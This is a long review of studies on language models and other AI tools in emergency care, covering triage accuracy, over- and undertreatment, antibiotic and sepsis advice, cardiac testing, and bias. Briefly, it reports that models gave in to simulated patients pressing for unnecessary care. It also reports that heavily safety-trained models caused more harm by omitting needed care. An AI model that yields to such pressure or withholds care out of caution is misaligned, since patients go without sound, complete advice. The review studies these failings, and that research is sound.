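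A triage tool that agrees more often with nurses can be less safe. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, tested small language models on 353 visits to a children's emergency department. When they gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, short summaries instead of the raw triage notes, its disagreement with nurses fell from 59% to 52%, but its undertriage rate rose from 6% to 21%.

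Using **a doctor's judgement** as the standard can reverse the ranking. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two AI models, both now old, with physicians. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for about 76% of children, nurses for about 53% and Grok 3 for about 47%. These scores measure agreement, so physicians would also have scored about 53% if the nurses had been the standard.

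A panel depends less on one person's opinion, but its members may disagree on a large share of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026), three senior physicians in Lille judged 657 visits from the information available at triage and at first disagreed on 23.6% of them. For *AcuityBench*, five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases, and their agreement on 217 of them was hardly better than chance. The accuracy figures above leave out such cases, which makes the test fairer but removes many of the patients for whom a nurse would most want advice.

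A badly designed test can mislead even when its reference standard is good. The best model in Lille matched the panel on 90% of visits, far more often than nurses did. But it was right on all the visits used to train it and on only about half of the others. Because 80% of the visits were used for training, those results combine to about 90% overall, so the reported 90% probably includes the training visits. Only four of the 657 patients were in the most urgent group.

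**The patient's later outcome** doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the urgency, and the risk-score studies that Ashour and colleagues pooled use it as their standard. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* rejects it because a patient who is rightly rated as urgent may avoid intensive care thanks to prompt treatment. Admission to intensive care also depends on local habits and free beds. Most tests of risk scores use outcomes and most tests of language models use someone's judgement, so comparing their error rates can't show which kind of tool is safer.

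Combining the standards would work better for finding dangerous misses. Researchers could identify patients who died or needed intensive care after the tool gave them a low urgency level, then ask experts who don't know the outcomes to rate them from the triage information alone. If the experts rate a patient as urgent, the tool missed something a clinician could have seen at triage. If they don't, the triage information was probably not enough, and repeating vital signs might protect such patients better than a more accurate tool.

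## Does AI treatment advice lead to too much or too little care?

AI treatment advice can lead to too much or too little care. The same tool may recommend admitting a patient who could go home, and may leave out an antibiotic that another patient needs. Which error is more common depends on the decision, the patient information the tool is given and how the user phrases the question.

If a clinician followed the AI's advice, an error of commission would lead to overtreatment, and an error of omission, where the advice leaves something out, would lead to undertreatment. A single recommendation can cause both. For example, a patient with a kidney infection who gets an antibiotic that doesn't work against the bacteria responsible risks the drug's side effects while the infection remains untreated.

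Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which an LLM advising clinicians at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya erred towards both too much and too little care. Its advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases but was actively harmful in 7.8% of visits. Of the harmful advice, 46.2% involved unsuitable drugs and 31.6% omitted a critical possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

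### Three yes-or-no decisions

An early test on real emergency records shows how much the balance between too much and too little care can vary from one decision to the next. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4-turbo whether patients at a San Francisco hospital should be admitted, have imaging or get antibiotics. The model read only the history and examination from the first emergency doctor's notes. A resident physician (a qualified doctor still in specialist training) answered the same questions from the same notes.

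The table shows errors per 1,000 visits in samples that matched the hospital's usual rates of admission, imaging and antibiotic use. The model's ranges cover its results across four wordings of the question.

| | GPT-4-turbo | Resident |
|---|---|---|
| Missed admissions (of 238) | 1–6 | 87 |
| Unneeded admissions (of 762) | 417–568 | 79 |
| Missed imaging (of 630) | 68–149 | 103 |
| Unneeded imaging (of 370) | 112–188 | 109 |
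| Missed antibiotics (of 172) | 66–90 | 76 |
| Unneeded antibiotics (of 828) | 78–117 | 142 |

A hospital that followed GPT-4-turbo's advice on admission would have admitted 649 to 805 of the 1,000 patients instead of 238, more than hospitals have beds for. The model recommended antibiotics less often than the resident did and missed 38% to 52% of the prescriptions. GPT-4-turbo is outdated, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show that whether a model is cautious or aggressive can depend on the decision.

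Changing the wording of the question mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. The plainest question produced 568 unneeded admissions and one missed admission. A version that let the model answer at greater length produced 417 unneeded admissions and six missed ones, or about 30 fewer unneeded admissions for each additional miss. For antibiotics, the same change avoided only 1.6 unneeded prescriptions for each additional miss. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad as unneeded care should therefore prefer the longer version for admissions and the plainest one for antibiotics.

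This study scored answers against what the hospital's doctors did, which is not always what the patient needed. If a doctor prescribed antibiotics for a viral infection, a model that advised against them was marked wrong. The doctors could also use blood results that arrived after the first notes, which neither the model nor the resident had. The resident missed 37% of admissions and 44% of antibiotic prescriptions, and many of the model's apparent omissions are probably also due to the missing results.

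### Newer models don't all lean the same way

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same admission question, using 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, and the vital signs where staff had recorded them. The study again treated the doctors' own decision as the correct answer.

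| | Admitted patients the model would admit | Discharged patients the model would discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 75% | about 76% |
| Qwen 3 | about 79% | about 57% |
| GPT-5 Instant | under 25% | about 85% |

Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 recommended unneeded admissions three to five times as often as they missed needed ones. GPT-5 Instant would have sent home more than three quarters of the patients whom doctors admitted, and its agreement with the doctors was barely better than chance. The slower GPT-5 Thinking also missed more needed admissions than it recommended unneeded ones, although the paper describes its errors as a "dangerous" bias in one place and as fairly balanced in another.

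All seven models tended to give patients a more urgent triage level than the doctors had. GPT-5 Instant therefore overtriaged patients but recommended too few admissions in the same set of answers. A hospital can't infer from a tool's triage errors whether the tool will recommend too much or too little treatment.

The set-up may have made some models look worse than they are. Nedos and colleagues used one fixed prompt to ask for the triage level, the right clinic and the admission decision together, in a format that could be pasted into a spreadsheet, and didn't adapt the prompt to any model. All seven models have since been superseded.

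In another test with yes-or-no questions, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave written cases to ten physicians and five older LLMs, including GPT-4o, and asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%.

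The models' advice also depended on the patient's tone. When Gourabathina and colleagues had cases rewritten in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Because some rewrites may have changed medically relevant information, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over every type of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

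Patients in emergency departments also ask for particular treatments, and some models agree under pressure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency visits in which patients pressed for unnecessary care. The rate at which models agreed differed by 16.8 percentage points between clinical situations. The paper's hypothesis is that models give less weight to delayed harms, such as those from the radiation of an unneeded scan, than to immediate ones. If this is correct, tools would be least reliable at resisting the overtreatment that staff are least likely to notice, because the harm appears years later or falls on someone else.

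### When the model has to write the plan

Results are very different in tests where the model writes its own treatment plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these tests, NOHARM, which was built from 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. These were not emergency visits. Many of the patients could wait days for an answer, and a doctor had already decided that the case needed a specialist's opinion.

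For each case, the team listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Specialists rated whether each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how serious the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took or wrongly omitted it. The team then compared each model's plan with these ratings.

In the latest version, which covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools, the worst model's plans had the potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The first version covered 31 models and had similar results, with omissions accounting for 76.6% of severe errors. The worst model in that version made severe errors in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%.

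In those first results, a policy of reassuring every patient and doing nothing else would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any of the models. A program that picked actions from the menu at random would have made 64% of its severe errors by omission, compared with 76.6% for the models. Much of the imbalance therefore comes from the cases themselves, where there are more ways to do serious harm by leaving something out than by adding something.

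The most restrained model, o3 mini, recommended the fewest actions of doubtful value but produced an adequate plan in only 28% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Wu and colleagues also had ten internists work through 30 of the cases with their usual reference sources but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists on safety, and the average model was more likely than the internists to include every important step. The models and the internists recommended doubtful actions about equally often.

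*IatroBench* (2026) scored answers separately for harm by omission and by commission, and it also found more harm by omission in answers from Claude Opus (0.79 against 0.16) and GPT-5.2 (1.13 against 0.09). The researchers had ranked these two models beforehand as the most heavily trained for safety and had predicted this pattern. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 4 Maverick ranked lower on it and had by far the highest omission score, at 2.28. A version of Claude Opus did the scoring, so its low harm scores for Claude Opus are somewhat suspect.

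### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A 60-year-old with fever and back pain may have an abscess pressing on the spinal cord. Asking a model whether this patient needs imaging already suggests the right action, so the model only has to confirm it. A model asked for a plan has to identify the possible abscess and recommend the scan without that hint. Its plan may look complete because it covers painkillers, blood tests and a follow-up visit, yet omit the scan needed to prevent paralysis.

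The yes-or-no format makes it easy to recommend too much, because a model can approve each intervention separately without having to consider the total. An open plan can lead to too little care, because any intervention the model doesn't mention counts as a no. The free-form replies in *AcuityBench* similarly shifted towards undertriage.

Whether a study finds too much or too little care also depends on how it scores errors. Williams and colleagues counted an unneeded admission and a missed one as one error each, while NOHARM's headline figure counts only severe harm. When mild errors are included, omissions made up only half of all the harmful errors in NOHARM's first version. An unneeded scan seldom severely harms the patient who has it. It may delay someone else's scan, but NOHARM rates only the effect on the patient in the case. A test that included harm to other patients would give unneeded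 care more weight.

The patients also differ. Three quarters of those in San Francisco went home, so a model that tended to recommend too much care had many chances to do so. In NOHARM, each case was difficult enough that a doctor had asked for help, so a model had more chances to miss something the patient needed.

Question format is only part of the explanation, since even on yes-or-no questions GPT-4-turbo missed many antibiotic prescriptions and GPT-5 Instant missed most admissions. A study could separate the effect of format from that of the cases by giving the same models the same emergency patients in both formats.

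Hospitals can already make some use of this. If the software advises on one intervention at a time, staff should watch for a rise in admissions, scans and prescriptions. If it drafts whole plans, the main danger is that they omit necessary care, which tracking those increases won't reveal. Someone should therefore check the drafts against a list of essential steps for the patient's complaint.

### A better diagnosis is not yet a better treatment

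A model that diagnoses well might also give good treatment advice. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) provides the strongest evidence on diagnosis in an emergency department. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital, from three points in each visit. Two other physicians graded the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

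| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where the least information was available. It got 51 of the 76 patients right at that stage, compared with 42 for the better physician. The model dates from 2024, so current ones probably do better.

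This result is impressive, but nobody acted on the diagnoses, and for several reasons, acting on them might not have made patients safer.

A doctor and an AI model may rank diagnoses differently but choose the same next step. If a breathless patient has a clot in the lung, a doctor who thinks pneumonia is more likely but wants to exclude a clot orders the same scan as a model that ranks the clot first. Clinicians may also agree on a diagnosis but disagree about treatment, as when a patient has a small clot but blood thinners are risky because of a bleed in the brain last month. A list that includes every dangerous possibility will tend to score well for diagnosis, but a department that tested for everything on it would scan many healthy people.

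An overall score can also hide whether an answer includes the most important diagnoses. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot miss" diagnoses each answer included at the triage stage. The model typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than physicians or the older GPT-4. But with only 18 cases, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

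The team tested treatment decisions directly on five written cases. An early version of o1 scored 89%, while physicians scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with help from GPT-4. The gap is very large, but it comes from only five cases. If the marking scheme mainly gave points for correct steps, unnecessary steps may also have lowered the scores very little.

The paper calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept and notes that emergency decisions are often about triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next rather than the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that deploying the model would not by itself make a difference to patient care. He sees it as a second check that could warn doctors when they may be heading in the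 wrong direction. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who took no part in the study, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the open question is how to fit such a model into clinical work so that care improves.

### Choosing an antibiotic

Advice on antibiotics involves at least two decisions, whether to give one and which one to give. The choice of drug can also result in too little or too much treatment, since a drug that is too narrow may fail to treat the infection and one that is too broad adds to the harms of antibiotic overuse.

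*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared the antibiotic choices of an OpenAI model and doctors for 493 internal medicine admissions at an emergency hospital in Bucharest. The model used local resistance data and made its choices retrospectively, so they did not affect patients' treatment. The researchers wrote rules for when a patient's condition justified each of three kinds of broad-spectrum drug.

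The doctors broke these rules in 17.0% of admissions and the model in 4.9%. The model chose at least one of the three kinds of drug for 39.6% of patients, compared with 58.6% for the doctors. Among the 158 patients with laboratory results, the model's choice was active against the bacteria in 110 and the doctors' choice in 97, even though narrower drugs would be expected to miss more infections. The model might therefore have reduced both overtreatment and undertreatment.

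That conclusion needs caution. Laboratories identified the bacteria in only a third of the patients, and those patients may not resemble the rest. The 17.0% and 4.9% measure agreement with the researchers' rules, and a doctor who sees that a patient is getting worse may have good reason to break them. The model also broke the rules in 16 admissions where the doctors had followed them. No one knows whether its choices would have led to fewer deaths or side effects.

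The study also can't show whether the model recommends antibiotics for people who don't need them, because every patient had already received some. The study excluded 262 admissions in which the patient got none in the first 24 hours. In five of the 493 admissions, the model advised against antibiotics. Whether that advice was sensible or dangerous is the kind of question that matters most in an emergency department, where most patients with a fever have not yet been treated.

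### Sepsis alerts

A sepsis alert can prompt a doctor to start antibiotics, though it doesn't choose the drug. Its missed cases and false alarms therefore affect antibiotic use, and an inaccurate alert can produce many of both.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a sepsis alert made by Epic, a company whose electronic records many American hospitals use. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, so the results are not specific to the emergency department. At the threshold they studied, the alert fired in 18% of stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It correctly flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Its other correct alerts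 gave doctors little information that they weren't already acting on.

A different threshold would not have helped much, because the score's AUC was only 0.63. Epic has since released a new version of the model.

Even a mediocre alert may help if the department responds to it sensibly. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of Epic's alert with 598 emergency patients. In one group, the alert appeared in the patient's record and went to a pharmacist in the department. Half of the patients in this group had antibiotics within 2.3 hours of arriving, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks. The share of patients who got antibiotics didn't differ between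 the groups, so in this trial the alert made treatment faster but not more common. The trial was small and covered one health system, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much as the software.

Larger studies of deaths are harder to interpret. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, examined a sepsis alert called TREWS. They followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But clinicians probably confirm alerts faster when the sepsis is obvious and the ward is quiet, and both could improve survival regardless of the software. The comparison also leaves out patients without sepsis who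 set off the alert and might have received unneeded drugs as a result.

### Too many heart tests and too few

Doctors overtest and undertest even without AI. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined who had further tests for a blocked coronary artery across 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The tests were either a stress test, which uses exercise or a drug to make the heart work harder, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries. Catheterisation can find a blockage and allow treatment at once, but it can also cause kidney failure, damage to an artery and stroke.

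Researchers trained a model on two thirds of the patients to predict how likely a test was to find a blockage, then used it to sort the remaining third by risk. On average, testing looked worthwhile, at about $90,000 for each year of life gained, but 62% of the tests were wasteful, costing more than $150,000 per year of life. Many patients whom the model rated as high-risk were not tested. Over the next month, their rate of heart attacks and other serious cardiac events was above the level at which guidelines recommend testing, and about a third of those events were fatal.

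The doctors had some information that the model lacked, because it had no access to the patients' ECGs. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the estimated risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the untested patients at highest risk. A hospital that tested everyone the original model rated as high-risk would therefore have tested too many people. Tools that learn from past care generally have this problem. Their data include test results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test, and often omit the doctor's reasons for not testing the others.

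To check whether undertesting was real, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts, because some groups of staff test more than others and patients don't choose which group they get. Overall, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But the extra tests saved lives among patients at high predicted risk, whose death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points lower in the highest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. The number of patients who should have been tested but weren't is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 16% to almost 100% of the number who were tested.

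Doctors seemed to rely on too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to textbook symptoms such as chest pain. Telling them to order fewer tests would reduce waste but lead to more missed heart attacks, and telling them to order more would do the opposite. A tool that ranks patients accurately could, in principle, reduce both waste and missed heart attacks.

The RAPIDxAI trial tested an AI tool in 12 South Australian emergency departments. The tool helps doctors interpret levels of troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases into the blood when it is damaged. A raised level may mean a heart attack caused by a ruptured plaque in a coronary artery (type 1), but sepsis and kidney disease can also raise it. The tool estimated how likely each explanation was and recommended treatment. Six hospitals chosen at random used it in 2023, and the other six continued as before.

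The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) and the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) give the main results.

| | With AI | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiac readmission within 6 months | 26.0% | 26.4% |
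| Invasive angiography in patients the tool did not class as type 1 | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Statins in patients the tool classed as type 1 | 82% | 68% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days of going straight home | 0.86% | 1.1% |

The first row covers the 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. The hospitals with the tool did fewer angiographies (X-ray examinations of the coronary arteries, performed during catheterisation) in patients unlikely to benefit, and gave more statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients who would probably benefit. The tool seems to have reduced both overtreatment and undertreatment. But each group had only six hospitals, so part of the difference could reflect the hospitals' existing habits.

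Patients were no healthier six months later. This is not very surprising, because the tool classed only 303 patients in its group as type 1, so the rise in statin use amounts to about 42 people, too few to have much effect on the results of all 1,568 patients in the group, and fewer angiographies would mainly spare patients the procedure and its occasional complications. The trial's results were also compatible with anything from a 14% lower to a 14% higher rate of serious events, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

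The main danger of such a tool is that it falsely reassures a doctor, who then sends home a patient with a heart attack. The last row shows that this didn't happen more often with the AI. However, the row covers about 9,000 patients whom doctors discharged directly, and most of them never had a raised troponin, so the result is less reassuring about difficult cases.

Better interpretation of a heart test doesn't necessarily free up beds either. In 2026, the laboratory magazine CLP reported on a pooled analysis of five randomised trials with 110,933 patient visits. The trials compared a faster testing schedule, which doesn't use AI, with standard care. The faster schedule was about as safe, but patients stayed just as long and doctors sent no more of them straight home.

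## Which patients are misjudged more often?

Nurses appear to undertriage some groups of patients more often than others. An AI tool can learn this pattern from past records, and it can also make new errors when a patient's record has gaps or when staff have written about the patient with suspicion. In experiments, adding one detail about a patient changed AI models' advice, sometimes towards too little care and sometimes towards care the patient didn't need.

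### The pattern in human triage

In the Kaiser visits that Sax and colleagues studied in 2023, nurses were 41% more likely to undertriage Black men than white women, according to *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026). *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) covers 339,400 visits to one American children's emergency department. After adjustment for complaint, insurance, neighbourhood poverty and other illnesses, Black children had 30% lower odds than white children of an "emergent" triage rating and 23% lower odds of admission. PECARN's *Not all kids are triaged equally* reports that staff more often underestimated the needs of children from Hispanic, Black and Spanish-speaking families in behavioural health visits.

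These gaps don't prove that the nurses were wrong. Families without a regular doctor may bring children to hospital with milder illnesses, for which a less urgent triage level would be correct. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) raises this objection to observational studies in general.

The children's data allow a partial test of whether nurses demanded stronger signs of illness before rating a Black child as emergent. If they did, the Black children who got that rating should have been sicker than the white children who got it, and doctors should have admitted a larger share of them. Doctors admitted a smaller share. Either the Black children with that rating were less ill on average, or the doctors also underestimated how ill they were.

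Besides race and income, the department to which patients are referred can also help identify those at risk of undertriage. Wyatt, Markussen and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients*, analysed about 510,000 records from hospitals in Bergen and Trondheim. Undertriage affected 0.8% of all patients in Bergen and 0.2% in Trondheim. At both hospitals, it was most strongly associated with the referral department, and orthopaedic patients had a higher risk.

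Part of this may come from the definition of severe illness, which included going straight to an operating theatre, as someone with a broken ankle may do without being in danger. The Trondheim model also identified undertriaged patients only slightly better than guessing would (AUC about 0.6), so it provides little evidence about the causes of undertriage there.

### How a tool comes to miss more emergencies in one group

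A model trained on the triage levels nurses assigned can reproduce their bias as well as the effects of crowding. If nurses gave Black patients with chest pain level 3 where white patients got level 2, the model will tend to do the same. "The algorithms have no conscience," says Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins, in *When relying on historical data do not apply bias from past decisions*. His team left race and ethnicity out of the triage tool it developed. The tool therefore can't use them directly, but insurance, language and earlier visits can still act as proxies for them.

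Training a model on what later happened to patients solves only part of the problem, because staff also decide much of what happens to them. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) notes that an admission may depend on earlier decisions about tests and drugs. If doctors test one group less, they find less disease in it, and a model trained on their findings will rate that group as healthier.

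Gaps in the record can have a similar effect. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* notes that doctors underdiagnose various conditions in Black patients, so these patients' records may omit illnesses they have. A score that adds risk for kidney disease misses undiagnosed cases. A sepsis algorithm may also report a low risk simply because nobody ordered the tests, as *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023) warns. Developers commonly replace a missing test result with a normal value, which *Potential source of bias in AI models* considers a likely source of bias.

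The wording of the notes can also influence language models. One doctor may write that a patient still has severe pain, while another writes that he "insists" he does. The second version adds no medical information, but it suggests that the patient is exaggerating.

### One threshold, two miss rates

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags every patient whose predicted risk is 10% or more. Two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill, and each includes 100 emergencies. The first group has complete records. The second group's records lack past diagnoses, which halves the tool's risk predictions for those patients.

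With complete records, 60 of the 100 emergencies have a predicted risk of at least 20%, 25 are between 10% and 20%, and 15 are below 10%. Halving the predictions moves the middle 25 below the 10% threshold, along with 110 of the 150 patients who would have been false alarms.

| | Complete records | Records with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 85 | 60 |
| Emergencies missed | 15 | 40 |
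| False alarms | 150 | 40 |
| Patients classified correctly | 83.5% | 92% |

The tool misses 15% of emergencies in the first group and 40% in the second. It still looks more accurate in the second group, because the reduction in false alarms there is larger than the increase in missed emergencies. If only one patient in ten belonged to the second group, the overall miss rate would be 17.5%, and a hospital that didn't count misses by group could easily overlook the second group's higher rate.

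A 5% threshold for the second group would fix this example, but in a real hospital some patients in that group will have complete records. When records are sparse, asking patients about past illnesses before the tool calculates the risk would be better than changing the threshold.

Even with complete records, a tool can still miss a larger share of emergencies in some groups than in others. Serious infections in older people often cause only vague symptoms, so a larger share of their emergencies may get low scores even if the tool's predictions are right on average for their age.

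### Changing the patient's background

In a counterfactual audit, researchers test a model for bias by changing one detail about a patient and leaving the medical facts alone. Omar and colleagues published one in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

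The models' recommendations exposed poorer patients to undertesting and several other groups to needless care. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often recommended no further testing for those labelled as low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more likely to be sent for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, which, like the other models tested, is now old.

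*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers asked the models for an ESI level for 352 visits to a children's emergency department, first without any background and then with one added line, such as "requires interpreter at triage". They told the models in the prompt to ignore such information. They left one model out of the analysis because its answers were too inconsistent even when the input had not changed.

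The table shows how often a line about race or language changed the urgency level in five of the other nine.

| | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further on triage cases | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 27.4% | 44.3% |

Neither medical training nor size made a model stable. The two MedGemma models were unstable although they were built for medicine, and so was GPT-OSS-120B, although it is far larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

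However, an added line can change the model's answer regardless of its content, so these figures do not directly measure unequal treatment. With a line stating that the family spoke English, the original Qwen2.5-7B chose a less urgent level in 14.2% of cases and a more urgent one in 4.8%. With a line stating that the family needed an interpreter, the figures were 8.8% and 17.1%. English speakers were therefore at greater risk of undertriage than those who needed an interpreter, and at lower risk of overtriage. Housing had a similar effect. Mentioning stable housing lowered the urgency in 18.2% of cases, while mentioning unstable housing raised it in 15.6%.

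Further training on triage cases made Qwen2.5-7B's urgency ratings much steadier, though they still changed in response to some new information. Adding a line that the child was having a seizure made the rating more urgent in every case. But adding that the child had arrived during a night or weekend surge made it less urgent in 10.5% of cases, although a crowded department doesn't make a child less ill.

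Tests that change one patient detail at a time can also miss bias against particular combinations of characteristics. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between the sexes depended on the patient's race.

### Changing how the record describes the patient

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on written cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, comparing neutral notes with versions that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when given the stigmatising versions. One stigmatising sentence was enough to shift the choices, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment, and the wording mattered far more than the patient's race, sex or age.

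Less intensive care was not always worse in this test. For knee pain, the top score went to ordering an MRI scan and referring the patient to a surgeon, which not everyone with knee pain needs. Rewording some notes may also have removed useful facts. In one neutral note, a patient with sickle cell disease has eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needs opioids. In the stigmatising version, he is "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor, which gives the model less reason to choose a strong dose.

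Huang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias caused by stigmatising wording in notes, each on the model most affected in that case. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because it missed much of the stigmatising wording.

A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (Jarrett and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring harm because it uses real patients' outcomes. Alexander (2026) describes the method and main results in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

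The researchers paired patients from two American hospitals who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. They asked several models which patient should be seen first. With neutral records, the models did well above chance at picking the patient who later got worse. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and repeated the test, making 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail.

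Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model's choices at both hospitals. At worst, it led a model to stop choosing the sicker patient in 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording always caused more harmful changes than a neutral description of the same history, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. All these changes were towards less care for someone who needed it. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful changes.

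These results are a strong reason to check how a tool handles psychiatric history and frequent visits, but they don't show how much such details reduce its accuracy overall. The team added the detail to the patient who later got worse, so any loss of priority counted as harmful. If they had added it to the other patient, the same tendency would have produced the right answer. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often patients with such details in their records deteriorate.

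The studies disagree about race. Newer models may have become less sensitive to an explicit racial label, but in the same month as Alexander's report, Aljohani and colleagues reported large shifts in some open models. The studies also used different tasks, either choosing between two patients or assigning an ESI level. A hospital therefore can't rely on results from a model other than the one it uses.

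### From a changed answer to a harmed patient

When a model gives two answers to the same medical facts, at least one is usually wrong, but the experiment may not show which. If adding the word "homeless" moves a patient from level 3 to the more urgent level 2, the model may be overtriaging homeless people, or it may have underestimated the illness when the word was absent. Some background is also medically relevant. Aljohani and colleagues, for example, accept that concerns about a child's safety at home can justify more urgent care.

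None of these experiments observed a nurse acting on the advice, so their percentages are not rates of delayed treatment or injury.

A tool that gives steady answers may still be unfair. A model may be unaffected by the word "Black" and still underestimate how urgently Black patients need care because their records list fewer diagnoses. The steadier version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained partly on triage levels that nurses had assigned, and Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inherited the nurses' bias. To find such errors, a hospital has to compare how often the tool misses emergencies in each group of real patients.

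Some evidence suggests that a tool in use can narrow the gap. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, studied the introduction of AI triage at several sites, using data from Yale. Three of the study's seven authors, including Hinson, also list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a commercial company. AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities* reports that sensitivity rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for white patients. That would be a worthwhile gain if Black patients started with the lower sensitivity, though the change in specificity for each group matters too. AI CERTs is a training company, and its article is a weak source for these figures.

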